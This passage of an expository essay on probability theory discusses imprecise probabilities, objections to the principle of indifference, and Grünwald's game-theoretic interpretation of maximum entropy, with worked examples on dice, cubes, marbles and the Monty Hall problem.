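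Still, a disagreement about s is milder than the one between Mr X and Mrs Y. For the same data, the range from a larger s always contains the range from a smaller s, so two people who choose different values never contradict each other, and the one with the larger s just commits to less. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative model that also gives lower and upper probabilities and assumes nothing about the number of categories.

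A more basic complaint is that the number of possible colours sometimes seems to matter. Before any draws, many people would be less confident of red if the bag might hold fifty colours than if it might hold two, but Walley's range is 0 to 1 in both cases. A defender can say that this intuition comes from our experience with bags and marbles, which we are supposed to ignore in this example. That may be so, but it is hard to imagine knowing so little, so our intuitions about such cases are poor evidence for either side.

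### Equal ranges on competing lists

The philosophers James Joyce and Brian Weatherson have used the conflict between lists to argue for imprecise beliefs. They agree that we should treat alternatives equally when we have no reason to favour one, as the principle of indifference requires. They reject only the assumption that equal treatment means equal numbers, since they think we can give the alternatives equal ranges of probabilities instead.

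Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, tests this idea on a factory that makes identical cubes with sides of at most 2 feet. If we divide the lengths at 1 foot and treat the halves equally, a side is at most 1 foot with probability 1/2. But the area of a face is at most 4 square feet, and if we divide the areas into four equal intervals and treat those equally, the same cubes have probability 1/4. Joyce and Weatherson can give all six intervals the probability range from 0 to 1. Joyce has also considered a narrower range, because ranges that reach 0 or 1 cause other problems.

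Rinard proves that no narrower range works. Suppose every interval has the range from c to d. There are only two intervals of length, so when one has the highest probability, d, the other has the lowest, c, which must equal 1 − d. Now take a distribution in the set that gives one of the four intervals of area the probability d. The other three have a total probability of c, but each must have at least c, so c must be 0 and d must be 1. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, for example, three intervals that each need at least 0.2 would have a total of only 0.2. Rinard's full proof also covers ranges that exclude their endpoints.

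One could give up equal ranges and keep only the two distributions that caused the conflict, along with their mixtures. The probability of a small cube would then range from 1/4 to 1/2 under either description. But someone who also considered volume, which is at most 8 cubic feet, would extend the range down to 1/8. So the range depends on which quantities we consider, much as the single probability did.

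### When observations make no difference

The full range from 0 to 1 is consistent, but Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that it is never a rational response to ignorance. One urn contains a million marbles, all green except one white one, and we know nothing about the colours in a second urn. Surely we should be more confident of drawing green from the first. For our set of distributions to represent this, every distribution in it must give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999, so the range can't extend to 1.

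Rinard's other objection is that starting with the range from 0 to 1 prevents us from learning. We know that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and we give "all green" the range from 0 to 1. Each green marble we draw (and put back) multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten, so any fixed prior above zero gets very close to 1 after enough green marbles. But the set contains priors so small that even four billion green marbles raise them only to 1/2, or to 1/100, so the range is still 0 to 1.

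Walley accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling such priors "rather trivial models", suited to complete ignorance and not very useful in practice. He recommended nearly empty priors instead. If "all green" starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, four green marbles are enough to raise the whole range above 0.99. But then someone has to choose 0.01, and Rinard points out that any exact endpoint looks arbitrary. Rinard suggests using such an interval only to rule out the numbers outside it, and claiming nothing about the numbers inside it.

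The marble model starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next marble, but it can still learn because its priors treat the draws as related. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two marbles will be either both red or both not red, compared with 1/2 for two tosses of a fair coin to match. Fixing s limits how much the priors can outweigh the data, since even the most extreme one counts for only two draws.

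Even a small chance of recording errors can prevent this learning. Suppose that on each draw we have a one in a thousand chance of writing down the wrong colour. No number of reported reds then rules out a bag with no red marbles, whereas a single red would if our records were perfect. However many reds we report, the set contains a prior concentrated so heavily on bags with almost no red marbles that it outweighs the reports. The same is true of reports of other colours and bags with almost only red marbles, so the range of probabilities that the next marble is red stays at 0 to 1 however many marbles we draw.

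Observations can even widen a range. In a puzzle by Roger White, someone takes a statement we know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the statement or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. We can't see which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the statement on top. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before the toss, but now it ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed on top.

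White considers this absurd, because seeing the statement on top seems to give us no evidence about heads. But once we see it there, the coin shows heads exactly when the statement is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability of the statement. Seeing the statement on top is irrelevant to heads only if we gave the statement a probability of 1/2, and we did not.

### Acting on a range

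Walley's ranges can be read as betting prices. If red has a range from 0.25 to 0.417, a person will pay up to 25 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the next marble is red, and will sell such a ticket for 42 pence or more. Between those prices, she need not do either. If the range is 0 to 1, she need not buy at any positive price. Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. Defenders of ranges reply that being undecided between two options is different from finding them equally good, and that they want to represent the difference.

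Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, presses the objection with a sequence of two bets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, we know nothing about a coin's bias. The first bet loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. The second, which we hear about in advance, wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse the first and then the second. But anyone who takes both gains 5 however the coin lands.

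Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs could rule out refusing both bets. Chandler, and also Sahlin and Weirich, found a kind of rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele point out that the rule has odd consequences in other problems, and they think it may be permissible to refuse both bets. Rinard's *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (2015) responds to Elga's challenge with another theory of choice, and Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) compares such cases to moral dilemmas. None of these proposals has become standard. A person with a single probability avoids the problem, but when she has no evidence about the coin, her probability comes from the list of possibilities she started with.

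### Comparisons without numbers

White offers a different answer to the cube problem, without ranges of probabilities. If we had equal support for both lengths and for all four areas, we would have as much support for an area of 1 to 2 square feet as for an area of 1 to 4, because an area of 1 to 4 is the same as a side of 1 to 2 feet. But the support can't be equal, since the wider range includes the narrower one and much more. White concludes that at least one of our judgments of equal support was mistaken, and that the principle of indifference is not to blame. The argument is strong against equal support on both lists, but it doesn't identify the mistaken judgment, which a person needs to know to assign a probability.

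Norton accepts the consequence that White rejects. He drops the requirement that degrees of belief be probabilities and assigns the same degree of ignorance to both claims about the area. Eva objects in *Principles of Indifference* that this leads to bad bets. Someone equally confident in the two claims would take a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2 square feet, but wouldn't pay even a cent to swap it for one that pays the same if the area is between 1 and 4.

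Eva proposes using comparisons such as "I am more confident of this than of that" instead of probabilities. A person without evidence need not rank every pair of claims or call them equal. Eva argues that this treats all lists of possibilities alike without contradiction, and that people who start this way can still learn from evidence. But without probabilities, the method can't provide the expected values for which people use MaxEnt.

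## Which questions a maximum entropy distribution can answer

A person who needs expected values can also keep a single MaxEnt distribution and use it only for certain questions. Grünwald proposed this as a partial solution to Bertrand's paradox. He treats the MaxEnt distribution as the best strategy in a particular game. Outside that game, it may also give good answers to some questions but arbitrary answers to others, and we can often tell from the constraints which questions it answers well.

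### A game against Nature

The game has two players, Nature and an agent. Nature picks any distribution for the outcome that satisfies the constraints. The agent knows the constraints but not Nature's choice, and she announces a distribution Q. When outcome x happens, she loses −ln Q(x), the logarithmic loss, which is small if she gave x a high probability and infinite if she gave it none. She wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss.

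If the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 and their average must be 2, Nature must make 1 and 3 equally probable but can give 2 any probability. If the agent announces 1/3 for each outcome, she loses ln 3, or 1.099, whatever happens. If she announces 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, she loses only 0.693 when 2 happens but 1.386 otherwise, and Nature may have given 2 a probability of zero. If she announces 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the worst case is that 2 always happens, and she loses 1.609. Equal probabilities, which MaxEnt also gives, have the smallest worst-case loss.

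The same holds for any constraint on averages. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace the result at least to a 1979 paper by Topsøe and give a short proof. If the agent announces the MaxEnt distribution exp(λφ(x))/Z, her loss is ln Z − λφ(x). Its expected value depends only on the average of φ, which we know, so it is the same whichever permitted distribution Nature picks. For the die with an average of 4.5, it is always 1.614, the entropy of the MaxEnt distribution. If she announces any other distribution and Nature has picked the MaxEnt distribution, her expected loss is 1.614 plus the divergence of the MaxEnt distribution from hers, which is positive. So every other announcement has a higher worst-case expected loss.

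For some other constraints, the game and the usual rule give different answers. Suppose we learn that an event has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.95. The usual rule selects 0.1, which has the higher entropy. But an agent who announced 0.1 would lose 2.19 on average if the true probability were 0.95. If she announced 0.5, she would lose 0.693 in either case. Grünwald calls 0.1 "a dangerous guess" and considers 0.5 more reasonable.

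### Betting on a die

Logarithmic loss has a natural meaning in repeated betting. Suppose a lottery sells tickets for each outcome at the same price, and an agent spends all her capital on tickets in every round. If she played only once, she would do best on average by putting everything on the most probable outcome. Over many rounds, this would ruin her the first time a different outcome came up. Kelly gambling, the strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm of her winnings, almost certainly leaves her with the most money in the long run, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If she knows only the constraints, she gets the best guaranteed growth rate by dividing her capital according to the MaxEnt distribution.

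Suppose we know only that a die lands on an even number with probability 0.7. MaxEnt on the six faces gives each even face a probability of 0.233 and each odd face 0.1. In a lottery where a winning ticket pays six times its price, an agent who divides her capital among the faces in these proportions multiplies it by 1.4 when an even number comes up and by 0.6 when an odd number does. In the long run, her capital grows by about 8.6% a round, no matter how often the even number is a two.

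Suppose someone offers her a separate bet on a two, at £1 for a ticket that pays £5. With a probability of 0.233, the ticket is worth about £1.17, so it looks like a bargain. But the die might never land on two, and she would then lose £1 every time. In the lottery, her bets on 4 and 6 protected her if twos were rare, but a bet on a two alone gives her no such protection.

Grünwald concludes that we should think of the MaxEnt distribution as a strategy for the lottery, not as a guess at the true distribution that will serve for every prediction. He compares it to "naive Bayes" models in machine learning, which classify things by assuming, usually falsely, that their features are independent within each class. These models often classify very well, but they could be disastrous for predicting one feature from another.

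The underlying measure sets the odds, as the tickets of Mr X and Mrs Y do, so giving equal weights to a new sample space is like issuing a new set of tickets. But someone who only wants to know how probable an outcome is may have no lottery, and then no odds determine the weights.

### Four grades of use

Grünwald grades the uses of MaxEnt according to how far we can trust the answer. He starts from the set of measures that we consider possible. It may have only one member, as when the symmetry of a die leads us to weight its faces equally, or it may contain every measure if we know of no reason to exclude any. We then use MaxEnt to estimate the expected value of some quantity, perhaps after an observation. The estimate is:

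- *correct* if it equals the true value for every measure in the set and every distribution that satisfies the constraints;
- *calibrated* if it may be wrong for a particular observation but is right on average over a wider group of observations;
- *well defined* if every measure in the set gives the same estimate, which may be wrong;
- *ill defined* if different measures give different estimates.

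The die with a 0.7 probability of landing even illustrates all four. For the calibrated grade, suppose that a lamp shows red or green on each throw, and we don't know whether its colour is related to the result. With equal weights on the 12 combinations of face and colour, MaxEnt makes the die and the lamp independent, so the probability of an even number is still 0.7 after we see a red light. That figure is correct across all throws, though it may be badly wrong for the throws with a red light.

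| Event | Measures we consider possible | MaxEnt probability | True probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all | 0.7 | 0.7 | correct |
| Even, after a red light | equal weights on 12 combinations | 0.7 | 0 to 1 | calibrated |
| Two | equal weights on six faces | 0.233 | 0 to 0.7 | well defined |
| Two | all | depends on the measure | 0 to 0.7 | ill defined |

Grünwald's Theorem 3, about what the constraints fix, identifies the correct uses of MaxEnt when there is no observation to take into account. He admits that these uses seem trivial, since we could answer the same questions from the constraints alone. A less trivial use is predicting the agent's expected loss in the game, which the constraints also fix. She therefore knows how well she will do on average even if her distribution is wrong. In the lottery with the die, she can count on her 8.6%.

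If we consider every measure possible, the two middle grades disappear, and every use of MaxEnt is either correct or ill defined (Grünwald's Proposition 1). For questions without an observation, this is because suitable weights can make MaxEnt return any distribution that satisfies the constraints and rules out no outcome they allow. Unless we have a reason to exclude some measures, we can infer only what the constraints already imply.

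### Equal weights on the values of a function

To answer more questions, we have to narrow the set of measures. Grünwald proposes putting equal weights on the values of the function whose average we know, instead of on the outcomes. He argues that these values are what we really observe. They stay the same whichever list of outcomes we choose, as long as the list can express the constraint.

When the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 and the average is 2, the function has three values. Each value gets a weight of 1, so MaxEnt gives each a probability of 1/3. Splitting outcome 2 into two cells leaves its probability at 1/3, because the cells share a single weight of 1.

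The drawback is that we can answer fewer questions. According to Proposition 2, the expected value of a quantity ψ is the same for every list of outcomes if and only if φ determines ψ, meaning that any two possible outcomes with the same value of φ also have the same value of ψ. For the die that lands even with probability 0.7, φ is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. From φ we can tell whether the number is even, but not whether it is a two, because a four and a six also have the value 1. The probability of a two can therefore be anything between 0 and 0.7. In such cases, Grünwald thinks any more specific guess is "basically arbitrary" and advises against using MaxEnt at all.

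Without constraints, φ has the same value for every outcome, and the method gives no probability for any undecided event. Mr X and Mrs Y then no longer disagree about outcome 1, because neither of them gets a probability for it.

For constraints that state an exact average, this method groups outcomes the same way as Jaeger's version of MaxEnt, because we can move probability between two outcomes without breaking the constraint exactly when φ has the same value for both. To express that half of all birds fly, let φ be 1/2 for a bird that flies, −1/2 for a bird that doesn't, and 0 for anything else, with an average of 0. The three values define three groups, two of which contain birds, so both methods give a bird a probability of 2/3 in both vocabularies.

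### Are these weights any better?

Grünwald's proposal makes the answer independent of the list, but the new weights can still be wrong. Suppose we toss two coins and know that the number of heads averages 1. The proposal gives each of the three possible numbers a probability of 1/3, so the probability of at least one head is 2/3. Hardly anyone would defend this answer for coins, since equal weights on the four sequences give 3/4. The difference can be much larger with more tosses. If the number of heads in 100 tosses averages 60, equal weights on the 101 possible numbers give a probability of 0.16 for more than 90 heads, while equal weights on the sequences give less than one in a hundred billion.

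Grünwald could reply that coins have a natural sample space and that he would use it, as he does for dice. He recommends the other weights only when we have no reason to prefer any particular measure. This is a fair defence, but in those cases we have no more evidence for equal weights on the values than for equal weights on the outcomes. The proposal is a useful convention because people who know the same averages will choose the same weights, but this agreement doesn't make the probabilities more accurate.

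Jaynes defended MaxEnt with a result about long series of trials, which Grünwald (2008) generalises in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*. The result holds for any starting weights on the outcomes, so we can't use it to justify choosing equal weights over others. If we count each face of a die as one outcome, then in the vast majority of long sequences of throws with an average of 4.5, each face appears about as often as its MaxEnt probability, and about 34.7% of the throws are sixes. If we distinguish two kinds of six, there are many more sequences with a lot of sixes, and in most of those with an average of 4.5, about 42% of the throws are sixes. Even with the right weights, the actual sequence can differ from most of those we counted. In an example of Grünwald's, we later learn that the die lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, which is consistent with an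 average of 4.5 but rules out the vast majority of the sequences.

Under Grünwald's proposal, how much of the ordinary use of MaxEnt is still allowed depends on how finely the constraint functions divide up the outcomes. If we know the average of a die, we can still assign a probability to every face, because each face has a different number of spots. Several constraints together can divide the outcomes more finely than any one of them. Suppose a doctor knows how common each of ten symptoms is. Each constraint function is 1 if a patient has that symptom and 0 otherwise, and together the ten functions distinguish all 1,024 combinations of symptoms. The doctor can therefore use MaxEnt for any question about the symptoms. MaxEnt treats the symptoms as independent, so if two of them have frequencies of 0.3 and 0.5, a patient has both with probability 0.15. But a doctor who knows only the first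 frequency can't use MaxEnt to answer questions about the second symptom.

| What we know | Event | Equal weights on outcomes | Equal weights on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number has probability 0.7 | two | 0.233 | no answer |
| Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 average 2 | outcome 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, with outcome 2 split into two | outcome 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A die averages 4.5 | six | 0.347 | 0.347 |
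| Heads in two tosses average 1 | at least one head | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Two symptoms have frequencies 0.3 and 0.5 | both symptoms | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | outcome 1 of three | 1/3 | no answer |

A small gain in information can also take us from no answer to a definite one, as in Jaeger's version. Grünwald states that adjusted versions of his results hold when we know only that an average is at least some number. If we know only that the average of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 is at least 1, we have learned nothing, and there should be no answer. Learning that the average is at least 1.01 adds almost no information, but equal weights satisfy this constraint, so each outcome gets a probability of 1/3.

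### Other games

Logarithmic loss suits repeated betting and data compression, where it corresponds to the length of a coded message. Other tasks may need a different loss, so Grünwald and Dawid generalise entropy to any loss function. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss possible for someone who knows that distribution. With logarithmic loss, this is Shannon's formula. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, we can find the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss by first maximising the entropy defined by that loss function.

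Their running example has three equally spaced outcomes and a known average. The table applies their solutions to the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with an average of 2.5. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each outcome's announced probability and 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't. Under zero-one loss, the agent names one outcome and loses 1 if she is wrong.

| Loss | Entropy | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
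|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ p ln p | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p² | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Zero-one | 1 − largest p | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The distribution for zero-one loss gives outcome 1 a probability of zero. This does no harm to someone who only has to name an outcome. With an average of 2.5, outcome 3 always has a probability of at least 1/2, so she should name 3, and her worst case is that outcome 1 never happens. Under logarithmic loss, announcing this distribution would risk an infinite loss, because the average allows outcome 1 a probability of up to 1/4.

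People with the same information and the same list can therefore get different distributions if their tasks differ. But changing the loss doesn't reconcile Mr X and Mrs Y, because all three losses lead to equal probabilities when there are no constraints. Grünwald and Dawid note that under logarithmic loss, changing the underlying measure changes the whole decision problem. Whether the MaxEnt distribution is best can also depend on whether we measure loss per outcome or in total. Grünwald shows that for a long series of outcomes that satisfies the constraints, it has the lowest worst-case loss per outcome. It also has the lowest total loss if there are one or two constraint functions, but with three or more, some other distributions consistently do better.

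Jaynes was looking for the probabilities that a body of information warrants, whereas the interpretation of MaxEnt as a game provides a cautious way to act on that information. Nature is not really an opponent, and preparing for the worst case is different from believing that it is likely. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise MaxEnt, and they warn that worst-case methods have problems of their own. Their result gives people who already accept worst-case reasoning a good reason to maximise entropy, but it doesn't establish what they should believe.

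### Safe probabilities

In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) returns to the idea that a distribution may be reliable only for some purposes. He looks for a middle way between using a single distribution and giving a range of probabilities. A person starts with the set of all distributions that might be true, but makes her predictions with a single "pragmatic" distribution, which may be false. The pragmatic distribution is safe for a task if her predictions turn out as good, on average, as she would expect if it were true.

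The die and the lamp have the same structure as one of his examples. If we keep every distribution that gives an even number probability 0.7 and update them all after a red light, the probability of an even number ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens after a green light, so looking at the lamp always makes us less certain, much like seeing the coin in White's puzzle. Grünwald's alternative is to ignore the lamp and stay with 0.7. This is safe if we face the same bet whatever the colour, but not if someone can offer us a different bet when the light is red, because the die might always land odd on those throws.

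The Monty Hall problem also involves a choice of weights. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 or 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either door, and the usual solution assumes that he chooses between them with equal probability. The car is then behind door 1 with probability 1/3 whichever door he opens, so the contestant should switch. Critics have objected that nobody knows how the host chooses. Grünwald shows that the assumption is harmless here, since a contestant who always switches wins two times in three however the host chooses. But the assumption is not safe for every bet. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, switching wins only half the time after he opens it, and anyone who stakes $2 to win $1 on switching in those rounds will lose money on average.

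*Robust Probability Updating (2015)* studies games of this type between a quizmaster and a contestant. In many of them, the maximum expected generalised entropy equals the contestant's smallest worst-case expected loss. Both players then have strategies that neither would gain by changing alone.

Safety is a weak requirement, though. Grünwald notes that a forecaster in the Netherlands who gave a 50% chance of rain every day would be roughly calibrated but not very useful. We also want good predictions, but he leaves the general connection between safety and worst-case optimality to future work.

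Grünwald suggests that objective Bayesians could treat their probabilities as a willingness to bet on some events and not others, and use the idea to decide which. With Jeffreys' prior for a coin of unknown bias, a probability of heads below 0.01 is ten times as likely as one between 0.495 and 0.505. He doubts that most objective Bayesians would bet on this before seeing any tosses. The suggestion would not give Mr X and Mrs Y a betting price for outcome 1. They have no constraints and any distribution might be true, so neither 1/3 nor 1/2 is safe for a bet on that outcome alone.
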